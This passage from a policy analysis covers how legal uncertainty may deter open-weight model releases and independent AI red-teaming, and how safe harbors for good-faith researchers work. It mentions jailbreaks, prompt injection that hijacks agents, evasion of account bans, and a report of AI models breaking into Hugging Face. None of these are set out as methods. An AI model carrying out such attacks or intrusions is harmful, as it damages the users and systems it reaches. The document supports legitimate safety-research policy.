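The directive's limits should calm some fears. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used solely for work, or loss of private data. If a criminal uses an open model to break into a company's network, the company cannot use this law against the model's developer. Developers of open models may even have an advantage over companies that host their own models, because a maker that can still update a product can be liable for failing to supply safety updates. It is also unclear whether publishing a corrected version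 counts as being able to update the old copies.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI liability directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove claims based on a developer's fault, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. Such claims remain under national law, which differs between member states, so the withdrawal removed a possible new burden without making the existing law clearer. The proposal never became law, so it could have discouraged releases only because developers expected that it might, and that effect should have faded after the withdrawal.

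### American rules

American developers face ordinary negligence and product liability claims, mostly under state law, and a growing set of state AI statutes. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York followed with a similar law that December. These laws mainly require disclosure, which developers of open-weight models can provide as easily as developers of closed models.

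The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. A budget bill included a moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so developers must keep complying unless Congress or a court intervenes. They also have to guess which duties will survive, and so whether money spent on compliance will be wasted.

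A law can also reach open projects by accident. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, describes a 2025 California law that required providers of operating systems to collect users' ages. It seemed to apply to volunteers who maintain versions of Linux, some of which have no central user accounts, and to people who contributed code to them. Open-source groups warned that smaller projects might have to stop serving the state. Lawmakers then excluded providers whose licences let anyone copy, share and change the software, and Colorado took a similar approach. Slater concludes that legal duties should depend on what a developer knows and controls. The episode shows that a drafting error can threaten lawful projects and that legislators can fix it, but it does not show how many projects gave up before the fix.

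Federal policy on open releases changed direction within weeks in 2026. In July, Masnick (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that the Trump administration had considered banning or limiting open-weight models. Nvidia organised a letter against the idea, which more than 250 organisations signed, according to Slater. OpenAI and Google joined late, leaving Anthropic as the only leading developer that had not signed. In the text published by Microsoft (2026), the signatories ask for targeted measures against the theft of closed models instead of "sweeping restrictions" on widely used techniques. But in August, according to Reuters, the administration told developers that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests.

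Courts might block a licensing system for releases on free speech grounds, but Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are protected speech (*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*).

### Meta's refusal in Europe

The most cited example of law holding back an open release is Meta's decision in July 2024 to keep its multimodal Llama models, which process images, audio and video as well as text, out of the EU. Meta blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). According to heise online's *Meta*, it was unclear at the time which EU law was responsible. Axios reported that the AI Act was not the problem. Meta was in a dispute over whether the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, allowed it to train models on Europeans' public posts.

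Meta had announced the training in May and sent users more than two billion notifications offering a way to opt out. Regulators ordered it to pause in June and sent dozens of questions about two weeks later. Meta said it had briefed the regulators months in advance and received little feedback. It planned to launch the same models in Britain, which has a nearly identical privacy law, because it did not see the same uncertainty there.

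The contrast with Britain makes this unusually good evidence, since the duties were almost the same and the main difference was how predictably regulators applied them. But the evidence is Meta's own account of its motives, given during a dispute with those regulators, and withholding a popular model was also a way to put pressure on them. Meta said Google and OpenAI were already training on European data, which suggests that its rivals faced the same law and judged the risk acceptable.

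The limits that followed applied to European developers but not to European consumers. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* grants no rights in Llama 4's multimodal models to individuals domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. Meta's FAQ lists similar limits for Llama 3.2 and 3.3. A French start-up could not build on these models, but an American competitor could do so, even with staff in Paris, and sell the result in France.

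A privacy dispute about training data does not obviously explain this design, because the weights are the same whoever uses them. The design fits better with Meta trying to reduce its own dealings in the EU market, or to put pressure on European politicians through European companies. The AI Act may also have mattered more by the time of Llama 4, even if it was not the original reason.

Meta began training on Europeans' public posts in May 2025, after the Irish regulator let it proceed. Its next open model, Muse Glimmer, came out in August 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no geographical limits. That sequence fits the claim that regulatory doubt caused the earlier exclusions. But Meta also changed its whole model range in between, so the licence change alone is weak evidence.

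An estimate should count the episode as a restriction in one region, because the models came out elsewhere, Europeans could use products built on them, and Meta offered its text-only models in the EU throughout. A worldwide count of open-weight releases would show no loss.

### The warnings about SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of very large models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. It would also have required them to be able to shut a model down, and the state's attorney general could have sued them. Meta, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Critics such as the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that it would damage open-source development, because nobody can shut down a model that other people have downloaded. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September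 2024.

The criticism of the shutdown duty was largely out of date by then, because the final bill applied that duty only to models under the developer's control. The liability objection was stronger, because a developer would still have been responsible for copies and cheap modifications of its model, and its exposure would have depended partly on what other people did with them.

The bill covered only models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. In July 2024, while the bill was pending, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open-weight model at the time, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The bill would not have applied to it or to any earlier open-weight model, so its release doesn't show that developers were unafraid of the bill.

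Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so nobody can measure what effect it would have had. Meta has since turned away from open release, so anyone who predicted that the bill would end large American open releases has to explain why some ended without it.

### Why Meta closed its models and opened them again

Meta's decisions in 2026 are useful because they varied while the law changed little.

| Date | Decision | Explanation given or reported | EU duties on general-purpose models |
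|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Released Muse Spark without its weights | Safety concerns | In force, no fines yet |
| August 2026 | Published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model | Spreading AI widely; competing with Chinese developers | In force, with fines |
| September 2026 | Released Muse Spark 1.3 without deciding on its weights | None | In force, with fines |
| October 2026 | Published the weights of Muse Spark Open but kept the stronger Muse Wonder closed | Security and performance | In force, with fines |

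Meta returned to open weights eight days after the Commission's power to fine it took effect. It did so although it had refused to sign the code of practice that would have given it a recognised way to show compliance, as Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. If EU law had been the main obstacle, Meta should have been most cautious once it could be fined.

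Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the EU's open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, a category that includes the strongest models. A company avoiding the EU's heavier duties would therefore open its weaker models and close its strongest, but so would a company that worried about misuse or wanted to sell its best product. The heavier duties apply to a strong model even if its developer keeps it closed, so closing Muse Wonder would not have avoided them, though it would have made them easier to meet.

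Commercial motives explain the changes better. Reuters reports that Llama 4's poor reception led Meta to change its strategy, and Fortune (2026) describes the return to open models as a possible attempt to regain momentum. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had already warned in July 2025, when writing about the risks of very powerful AI, that Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI* reports that Meta gave safety as its reason for withholding Muse Spark's weights earlier in 2026. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta has since said its independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases. Minutes of the directors' decisions would be much better evidence than public statements.

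Zuckerberg blames the law for part of America's lag behind China, arguing that American developers face more restrictions on training data. If he is right, these restrictions make American open models weaker without deterring anyone from releasing them, so a count of releases would miss the effect.

### The Chinese lead

*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed. This difference can't simply be attributed to American or European law, because EU duties also apply to Chinese companies that offer models in the EU. Those companies may expect weaker enforcement, though, and so see less legal risk under the same rules.

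Europe's own record is also evidence against a simple legal explanation. The French company Mistral has released Large 4, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, although it has no home market outside the EU to fall back on.

Clearer law would not remove all of American companies' reasons for keeping their models closed. The Manhattan Institute report attributes their refusal to open even older models partly to fear of distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to copy a stronger one. Publishing the weights makes this easier. A company with a profitable closed model also gives up more by opening it than a challenger that needs users. If these motives outweigh legal concerns, legal changes will alter few decisions at the leading American companies and more at those already inclined to publish.

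### Counting releases

Tracking each developer's releases would be better than counting open-weight models by country, which would show the Chinese lead but not what caused it. The record should include the share of its new models that each developer opens, how long it takes to publish their weights, and whether the licences exclude any region. It should list each model separately, because Meta's exclusions applied to its multimodal models but not its text-only ones. Re-uploaded copies and small modifications on hosting sites should not count as new releases.

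The AI Act's duties reach every developer that supplies the EU, so it is hard to find a comparison group. Researchers could instead look at models near the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. If open developers fear the systemic-risk duties, unusually many of their models should fall just below the threshold and few just above it. Closed models would show whether cost alone produces the same gap, although their developers also have some reason to stay below the threshold. The test could easily miss a real effect, because many companies keep their training figures secret and the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

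Surveys of AI firms need care because the sponsor often has a stake in the answer. Amazon Web Services, for example, paid the consultancy Strand Partners to survey European businesses about AI and its regulation. Most businesses use AI models but do not train them, so their complaints about unclear rules are weak evidence about decisions to publish weights. A useful survey would ask developers to list the models they finished in the past year and kept closed, then rank legal risk, lost revenue, misuse and copying as reasons. An academic group with independent funding would be a better sponsor than a cloud company or a campaign for stricter rules.

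### Releases that should be held back

Some withheld releases are no loss to the public. Hedlin notes that users can often easily remove an open model's safeguards. He also cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a closed model can restrict access while it works on a fix. Khawam (2026) stresses in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that an open developer loses control when it publishes the weights, so its only chance to deal with such an ability is before release.

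Strict liability therefore works as intended when a developer abandons a model because it would have to pay for the harm the model is likely to cause, and that harm exceeds the model's benefit.

An open developer pays for the harm a release causes but collects little of the benefit. Suppose, with invented figures, that a release would be worth $50 million to its users, cause $5 million of harm and earn its developer $1 million. A clear rule making the developer pay for all the harm would stop the release, even though it would leave the public $45 million better off. Making the law clearer would therefore not be enough to make this release happen. Supporters of strict rules can answer that the harm from a very capable model might be far larger than any developer could pay, and that nobody can estimate it reliably before release.

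Open models also help defenders. Reuters reported that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face had to use a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself because closed models restricted cybersecurity work.

Criminals and honest users can already download similar open-weight Chinese models, so an American release adds less harm and less benefit than it otherwise would. But the Chinese models may be less secure. The Manhattan Institute cites US government testing that found them far easier to jailbreak and hijack than American models. A rule that stops only American releases could therefore leave dangerous abilities available while moving ordinary users to less secure models. This argument is weakest for a model stronger than any already available for download, because withholding its weights still keeps a new ability from criminals.

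## A worked estimate for a proposed AI rule

Suppose the US Congress is considering a rule that anyone who develops, releases or tests an AI model must take "reasonable care" against "foreseeable misuse". The bill defines neither phrase, and anyone harmed by misuse may sue for damages. The loss of lawful activity in its first year is

activity lost = baseline × exposed share × response share × (1 − replaced share)

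The baseline is the amount of activity that would happen in the year without the legal uncertainty. The replaced share is the part of the affected activity that still happens, but on another model, in another country or by someone else.

This estimate assumes that, under the rule, a tester takes reasonable care if she gives the developer 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and a developer takes reasonable care if it runs standard misuse tests before release. The estimate excludes work that falls short of these standards, because the rule is meant to deter it.

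The estimate also needs a comparison case, which here is the same rule with a regulator's checklist of exactly what both phrases require. Duties and compliance costs are the same in both cases, so any difference comes from uncertainty about what the rule requires. Present-day counts have to serve as the baseline, and they already reflect whatever existing law discourages, so the result is an additional loss.

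Every share below without a named source is the author's own guess, and all the results are the author's own estimates.

### Baselines

Bug-bounty programmes, in which organisations pay outsiders to report flaws, provide a rough count of outside red-teaming. HackerOne's *Security Research Report 2026* (2026) draws on 92,194 valid reports of all kinds from July 2025 to June 2026. Its headline figures show that valid AI reports grew 222% in two years, but not how many there were. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) had put the growth at 210% in one year. If the company counted the same way both times, AI reports grew by only about 4% in the latest year, and a baseline projected from the 210% growth rate would be three times too high.

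If AI accounts for 3% of all valid reports, the baseline is about 2,800 a year. That is about 2.5 reports for each of the 1,121 programmes that had AI in scope or received a valid AI report in the year to June 2025, which seems plausible. The baseline would be about 1,800 at 2% and 4,600 at 5%. HackerOne (2025) says in its press release that all 1,121 programmes had AI in scope, a stronger claim than the label in its report supports.

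These reports come mostly from tests that companies invited, so they largely omit uninvited red-teaming. An invitation protects a tester only from legal action by the company that issued it. Under the proposed rule, a fraud victim could still sue the tester for publishing the jailbreak that the fraudster used.

The estimate for other independent safety research starts with counts of conference papers. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers made up 6.4% of the 20,160 accepted in 2025, or about 1,300, up from 0.5% in 2020. *Brainrot* (2026) covers fewer conferences but counts more than 2,000 safety papers in 2025, presumably because it defines safety more broadly. Both counts include papers by developers' own staff and papers on jailbreaks, which belong under red-teaming. Keeping half of each count to allow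 for this gives 650 and 1,000, with 800 as a middle figure. Half may be too low, since *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that 211 of the 248 evaluation sources published after a model's release came entirely from third parties.

Counts of open-weight models differ far more. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 prominent open language models released between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and March 2026, or roughly 450 a year. *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026) lists 15 notable releases in 29 days, or about 190 a year. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), the number of public models on Hugging Face rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026, or roughly 900,000 a year. That is nearly 5,000 times the lowest of these rates, but 85.6% of the models on the site have had fewer than 200 downloads,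 and many are conversions of other people's work.

The estimate uses 190, 450 and 900. The high figure allows for growth since 2022, which an average over the whole period understates.

### How wide a response share can be

In a 2017 survey by Gamero-Garrido and colleagues, 26% of respondents, about 29 of 110, said fear of legal action had made them drop or change a project. This is the closest thing to a measured response share. If none of the other 1,259 people invited had done so, the share would be 29 out of 1,369, or 2%.

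Even 26% is an upper limit only if nonrespondents were no more easily deterred than respondents. If every nonrespondent had changed a project, the share would be 94%. That figure is not a reasonable basis for planning, but the survey alone cannot rule it out.

The survey asked about people's whole careers, so neither 2% nor 26% is a yearly rate. A "yes" could refer to one project 15 years earlier or to three in the past month. If the risk were the same every year, 26% over a ten-year career would mean about 3% of researchers first changed a project in any given year. Some who answered "yes" had modified a project without abandoning it.

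The earlier formula for repeated decisions, 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, converts the career figures into the share of projects that the estimate needs.

| Share of people who ever changed a project | If each considered 5 projects | If each considered 20 projects |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 5.8% of projects | 1.5% of projects |
| 2% | 0.4% of projects | 0.1% of projects |

These figures are shares of all projects, but the response share applies only to projects exposed to legal risk. If a third of projects were exposed and researchers changed only those, the figures would triple, to a range of 0.3% to 17%. For researchers, the estimate uses 1%, 5% and 25%. The high case applies the career figure to a single year. That is too pessimistic for the laws the respondents had in mind, but a new rule that no court has interpreted could frighten people more.

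The response shares for companies that release models are 2%, 10% and 35%. These are looser guesses because the companies are not security researchers. The high figure is close to the 36% fall in implant patents after the lawsuits against suppliers, but that fall was due more to the cost of litigation than to legal uncertainty.

### The three estimates

For red-teaming, the middle estimate of the exposed share is 35%. That is the share of growth in AI reports that HackerOne put in its safety category, which covers problems such as harmful output. A rule about misuse would more plausibly apply to these problems than to ordinary security flaws. The high estimate of 70% assumes that people who report prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) also worry. The low estimate of 10% assumes that most testers abroad feel safe, since only about 15% of HackerOne's researchers were in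 the United States in 2025.

Replacement should be fairly common, because several people often attack the same model and those overseas can carry on. The middle case assumes 50%:

2,800 × 0.35 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.50) = 24.5 reports a year

Most other safety research is less exposed. A paper on how to interpret a model's internal workings gives a criminal little help, while a dataset of dangerous questions might give more. The middle exposed share is therefore 15%. A paper counts as replaced only if someone answers much the same question about a comparable model, so an author who switches to a safer topic replaces nothing. With 30% replaced, the middle case is

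800 × 0.15 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.30) = 4.2 papers a year

For open-weight models, the exposed share depends on which developers American courts can reach. In Lambert and Brand's data, American models account for 35% of downloads, Chinese models for 56% and European models for 8%. The middle case uses 35%, although downloads are a rough guide to the number of releases. The high case of 45% adds European developers. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of downloads, so if only larger models raise fears of misuse, the exposed share falls to about 10%.

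Chinese developers would replace much of what American ones withheld. By early 2026, 70% of new modified models were based on Chinese originals. Some users still prefer American models, though. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super each drew 17 to 20 times the downloads that Lambert and Brand set as a target for models of that size. The middle case assumes 60% replacement:

450 × 0.35 × 0.10 × (1 − 0.60) = 6.3 models a year

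| Activity | Case | Baseline | Exposed | Response | Replaced | Lost in a year | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside red-teaming (reports) | Low | 1,800 | 10% | 1% | 80% | 0.4 | 0.02% |
| | Middle | 2,800 | 35% | 5% | 50% | 25 | 0.9% |
| | High | 4,600 | 70% | 25% | 20% | 644 | 14% |
| Other safety research (papers) | Low | 650 | 5% | 1% | 60% | 0.1 | 0.02% |
| | Middle | 800 | 15% | 5% | 30% | 4 | 0.5% |
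| | High | 1,000 | 40% | 25% | 10% | 90 | 9% |
| Open-weight release (models) | Low | 190 | 10% | 2% | 90% | 0.04 | 0.02% |
| | Middle | 450 | 35% | 10% | 60% | 6 | 1.4% |
| | High | 900 | 45% | 35% | 20% | 113 | 13% |

The three totals should not be added together, because a bug report, a paper and a model are different things.

The low and high cases are extremes. The high case for red-teaming requires all four inputs to be at their pessimistic ends. If each independently had a one-in-ten chance of being that bad, the chance of all four would be one in 10,000. The inputs are not independent, since a rule that frightens more people will probably also seem to cover more work, so the true chance is higher but still small.

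The effect on open-weight models would also probably be less gradual than the middle estimate implies. AMD and Nvidia, which make AI chips, each published more than 200 open models in roughly the first seven months of 2026, according to The AI Wire, so one legal department can decide on hundreds of releases at once. A company is more likely to keep releasing models as before, or to stop altogether, than to withhold a tenth of them.

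### Which input matters most

Changing one input at a time, and leaving the others at their middle values, gives these ranges for the yearly loss.

| Input moved across its range | Red-teaming reports (middle case 25) | Safety papers (middle case 4) | Open models (middle case 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16 to 40 | 3 to 5 | 3 to 13 |
| Exposed share | 7 to 49 | 1 to 11 | 2 to 8 |
| Response share | 5 to 123 | 1 to 21 | 1 to 22 |
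| Replaced share | 10 to 39 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 13 |

The response share matters most in all three estimates because it is the most uncertain input. The formula weights the inputs equally, so doubling the baseline, the exposed share or the response share doubles the loss. An official who can fund only one study should use it to ask testers and developers how many exposed projects they dropped in the past year.

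A poorly chosen baseline can distort the estimate more than any of these ranges. Using Hugging Face's 900,000 new models a year instead of 450 raises the middle estimate of lost models from 6 to 12,600. Using all 92,194 bug reports instead of the 2,800 about AI raises the estimated red-teaming loss from 25 reports to more than 800.

### Delayed and relocated work

The formula counts a project that does not appear during the year as lost, although some will appear later. It also excludes replaced work from the total, although that work may have moved abroad. The table divides the affected projects in the middle cases by outcome.

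| What happens to the affected work | Red-teaming reports | Safety papers | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same people do it elsewhere | 14 | 1 | 2 |
| Someone else does much the same work | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| It appears a year or so late | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| It never appears | 15 | 2 | 3 |
| **Total affected** | **49** | **6** | **16** |

How much a delay matters depends on the work. Companies on HackerOne now take 62 days on average to fix a reported flaw, so a tester who hesitates for three months before reporting one more than doubles the time between discovery and repair. Leading models get most of their attention in the weeks after release, so releasing one a year late loses nearly all its value. Small, stable models are downloaded for years, and 13 of the 25 most downloaded on Hugging Face date from 2022, so releasing one late may lose little.

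Relocation can hurt one country without hurting the world as a whole. If an American company moves its open releases to a subsidiary abroad, the United States loses jobs and influence, but the global count of releases stays the same.

Some researchers continue their work anonymously. In the survey by Doe and Whittaker, 74% of researchers put their names on their reports, but one who had received legal demands wrote, "I do not submit anything with my name on it now." Anonymous work fits none of the rows above, though it is harder for others to check and does less for the researcher's career.

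### What the estimate leaves out

The formula counts projects but ignores their value. HackerOne's programmes paid $89.1 million for 92,194 valid reports in the latest year, or about $970 each, so testers would lose around $24,000 in payments for the 25 missing reports. The public could lose far more. In the previous year, 28% of valid reports concerned critical or high-severity flaws. At that rate, about seven of the missing 25 would be serious, and one of those could matter more than all the others. But the backlog of unresolved valid reports grew by 131% between 2024 and 2026, so some of the missing reports would not have led to a repair for a long time.

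The estimate also ignores the harm that the rule prevents, for example by forcing criminals to find their own jailbreaks instead of copying published ones. Developers with a duty of care may also test more, like the company in the earlier example that spent twice what the law was meant to require. At two and a half AI reports per programme, ten new bug-bounty programmes would offset the middle estimate of the loss, at least in number. The estimate therefore shows only how much lawful work the rule's vagueness might deter, not whether the rule is worth having.

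Effects measured in other fields provide a rough check. The middle cases, at 0.5% to 1.4% of the baseline, are far below the 14% to 36% fall in implant patents and the 47% fall in new apps after the GDPR. Those events brought actual lawsuits or new compliance costs, and the comparison case here excludes new costs. The high cases are a better starting point for anyone who expects the rule to produce a wave of lawsuits like the one against DuPont. Readers can check a government impact assessment or a published forecast the same way after removing its compliance costs and matching its baseline.

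### Judging someone else's figure

Most bad estimates of a chilling effect fail at least one of these checks.

- Look for a comparison case. Lambert and Brand report that Europe's share of new modified models fell from 58% in January 2024 to 4% in February 2026, and a campaigner could blame the EU's AI Act. But Europe's early lead rested entirely on models from the French company Mistral, and American models overtook them after Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, more than a year before the Act's duties for such models began.
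- See whether "concerned" has become "stopped". In the 2017 survey, only about half of those who had feared legal action had ever changed a project because of it. Awareness is weaker evidence still. The Linux Foundation's *Unaware and Uncertain* found that open-source developers knew few details of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on product security. That says little about how many of them will stop work.
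- Ask whether the cost would remain if the rule were perfectly clear. If a developer abandons a model because the required tests cost $2 million, a better definition of "reasonable care" will not bring it back.
- Check for double counting. One jailbreak study may produce both a bug report and a conference paper. An analyst may also multiply by the exposed share when the response share already covers all projects, which counts exposure twice and makes the loss too small.
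- Find out who paid and what they sell. HackerOne sells AI red-teaming and help with clearing backlogs, so rapid growth in both suits it. Lambert and Brand's data grew out of a campaign for investment in open models. Neither interest makes the figures wrong, but it is a reason to look at how they were defined.

As an invented example, suppose a trade group finds that 40% of researchers are "concerned" about the proposed rule and announces that the country would lose 40% of its independent safety papers, or 320 of 800 a year. If half of the concerned researchers ever change a project, as in 2017, then 20% of all researchers do so over a career. With 20 projects each, that is 1.1% of projects, or about nine papers a year. If others replace 30% of those, the loss is about six.

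## Safe harbors and exemptions, and how to check that they work

A safe harbor protects conduct that meets stated conditions from legal action or sanctions. Companies, prosecutors and legislators can all create one, but each can give up only its own power to punish.

| Tool | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Company promise | Claims by that company, and account bans if the promise covers them | Criminal charges and claims by anyone else |
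| Prosecutors' policy | Most charges under the laws it names, until officials withdraw it | Civil suits, account bans and other prosecutors |
| Statutory exemption | Liability for the conduct it describes | Account bans, foreign law and doubt about its conditions |
| Official guidance | Some doubt about what the law means | All liability, because courts need not follow the guidance |
| Legal defence fund or insurance | Some or all of the cost of a dispute | The dispute itself, and any prison sentence |

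In the earlier example, authors saw a 2% chance of a $150,000 dispute and dropped 15% of their projects. If a fund paid the $100,000 of legal fees, the expected cost would fall from $3,000 to $1,000, and they would drop 5%. If instead companies started three-quarters of the disputes and all of them promised not to sue, authors who trusted the promise would drop just under 4%. If authors expected companies to break the promise in a third of cases, they would drop 7.5%, and the fund would work better.

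### The 2024 proposal, clause by clause

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Longpre and colleagues, proposes wording for two promises that AI companies could make to researchers. The legal safe harbor would protect them from lawsuits, and the technical safe harbor would protect them from account suspensions. Both would apply to research on any behaviour that a company's usage policy forbids, including jailbreaks. Most existing promises covered only conventional security flaws.

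| What the company promises | Effect and limits |
|---|---|
| Not to threaten or sue anyone whose good-faith research follows its disclosure policy | Covers threatening letters, which are far more common than lawsuits |
| Not to bring DMCA claims over bypassed technical protections | Removes a small risk, if the Copyright Office is right about jailbreaks |
| To treat the research as "authorized" under the CFAA and similar state laws | Settles the question of unauthorised access between the company and the researcher |
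| To waive terms that forbid the research | Applies only to the research itself |
| To make known that the research was in good faith if someone else sues | Gives the researcher evidence but no money for lawyers |
| To make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise researchers' accounts | Weaker than the promise not to sue |
| Not to limit research because it may hurt the company's interests | Hard to enforce, because a company can give another reason |
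| To review access requests independently, hear appeals and restore wrongly closed accounts | Gives a banned researcher a remedy, but with no fixed deadline |

In return, researchers must test only the systems the policy covers, report flaws promptly and avoid disrupting services. They must also keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A researcher who comes across other people's data must stop, report it at once and delete any copies.

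Longpre and colleagues consider it most important that the company not have "sole discretion" over who acted in good faith. Protection would depend on the researcher's conduct, which she could defend in court. A court case is too slow to help someone who has lost an account, so they suggest that universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance, or that independent reviewers hear appeals. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers using Meta's social media data. An approving organisation would be responsible for any misuse by the researchers it approved. Longpre and colleagues admit that companies could undermine this system by choosing only a few partners and leaving out their critics.

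### HackerOne's safe harbor and OpenAI's bounty

HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, exempt researchers from some restrictive terms, and support researchers if third parties sue them. The agreement covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls. A rail operator whose chatbot runs on another developer's model could therefore authorise tests of its own chatbot, but probably not of the underlying model.

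HackerOne's guidance for customers addresses several weaknesses of older promises. A company cannot decide alone whether research was in good faith, and it cannot withdraw protection retroactively. If the two sides disagree, they should look to best practices and standards. This helps less with AI than with ordinary security testing, because researchers have not agreed on basic questions such as when to warn a company before publishing. The guidance does not name an arbitrator, and neither it nor the launch announcement includes a promise to keep a tester's account open.

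Adopting the safe harbor does not change which systems a company invites people to test, and prosecutors can still bring charges. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the Justice Department's charging policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, 2026).

On 25 March, OpenAI started a Safety Bug Bounty, which pays for reports of certain dangers that are not conventional security flaws, according to OpenAI (2026). It covers attacks that hijack an AI agent and make it leak a user's data or do something harmful, provided the attack works at least half the time. It also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways to evade account bans.

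OpenAI's public programme excludes jailbreaks, although the company sometimes runs private campaigns on particular dangers, such as biological risks. The tester in the earlier example, who used jailbreaks to get phishing emails, would probably earn nothing for her main finding, but she might be paid for showing how she got around her ban.

The announcement offers rewards but does not mention legal protection. OpenAI's 2024 waiver for some academic safety research may protect some of the same people. A bounty raises the value of a project to the researcher, while a safe harbor lowers its expected legal cost. If a company introduces both and reports rise, an evaluator cannot tell which one caused the increase.

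### How many companies have adopted one

We found no count of companies using HackerOne's AI safe harbor. The closest figure is for its Gold Standard Safe Harbor, introduced in 2022 for conventional security research. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), by the makers of an automated hacking tool, found it in 171 (29%) of the 590 programmes visible to one researcher's account. HackerOne now turns on the Gold Standard by default for new programmes, but customers must opt in to the AI version, so its adoption will probably be lower at first.

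The Gold Standard safe harbor was one of the six things the audit scored to rate programmes' suitability for AI tools, so it was bound to be common among the top programmes. The audit found it in 20 of the 21 most suitable programmes and reported it as the strongest predictor of suitability. More usefully, the audit found that 131 programmes banned automated testing and only two clearly allowed it. A tester who sends thousands of scripted prompts may break such a ban, which could put her good faith in doubt.

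Developers of leading models have been slow to offer broad protection. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that none of seven major developers protected outside research comprehensively, almost a year after more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for such protection. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) reports that several companies said they would not change their policies until the government made them. It recommends that Congress add AI platforms to a proposed safe harbor for social media research.

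### Countries that protect good-faith hackers

Belgium has protected good-faith hackers by law since 15 February 2023, according to the legal guide Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2025* (2025). A 2024 law revised the scheme. People may look for flaws in most systems located in Belgium without the owner's permission. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, a government agency, lists the conditions:

- The researcher does no more than she needs to do to prove the flaw, and does not demand payment that nobody agreed beforehand.
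- She sends the owner and the Centre a short notice within 24 hours of discovery, and a full report within 72 hours.
- She publishes no details that identify the flaw or the organisation without the Centre's consent.
- She gets a written agreement before testing the police, the defence ministry and some other sensitive bodies.

If a researcher meets all the conditions, Belgian law excuses acts that would otherwise be crimes, such as unauthorised access. The protection doesn't extend to other countries' laws, so it would be little help to someone testing a chatbot on American servers. It also covers only weaknesses that a cyber threat can exploit. A flaw that lets attackers hijack an agent would probably qualify, but a chatbot's tendency to give biased answers might not.

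The Centre's *Annual Report 2023* lists 98 coordinated disclosures handled in 2023, and its *Key figures 2025* (2026) lists 219 disclosed vulnerabilities in 2025. This is weak evidence that the law increased reporting, because the law was already in force for most of 2023, I found no count for 2022, and "coordinated disclosures" and "disclosed vulnerabilities" may not mean the same thing.

Other changes could also explain the rise. The government runs a contest in which hackers test its systems, and the 2024 edition produced 84 reports, according to News.belgium (2025). If the 2025 contest produced as many, and the 2023 count included none from a contest, the contest would account for about 70% of the increase. Incident notifications of all kinds rose by almost 70% in 2025. In *Cyber Threat Landscape and Actions Taken in Belgium* (2026), the Centre attributes this partly to new reporting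 duties and greater trust in its work.

The Netherlands has relied mainly on a national guideline that encourages organisations to publish disclosure policies. In the foreword to the revised version, *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2020), the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre says it received hundreds of reports in about five years. This shows people used the system, but without a count from before the guideline, nobody can tell how many would have reported anyway.

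More vulnerability reports do not necessarily lead to more repairs. Researchers from the University of Twente and the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure followed up on reports to 89 Dutch municipalities, and 44 did not respond within 90 days, according to HITB's *Many Dutch municipalities do not yet respond adequately to security vulnerabilities*.

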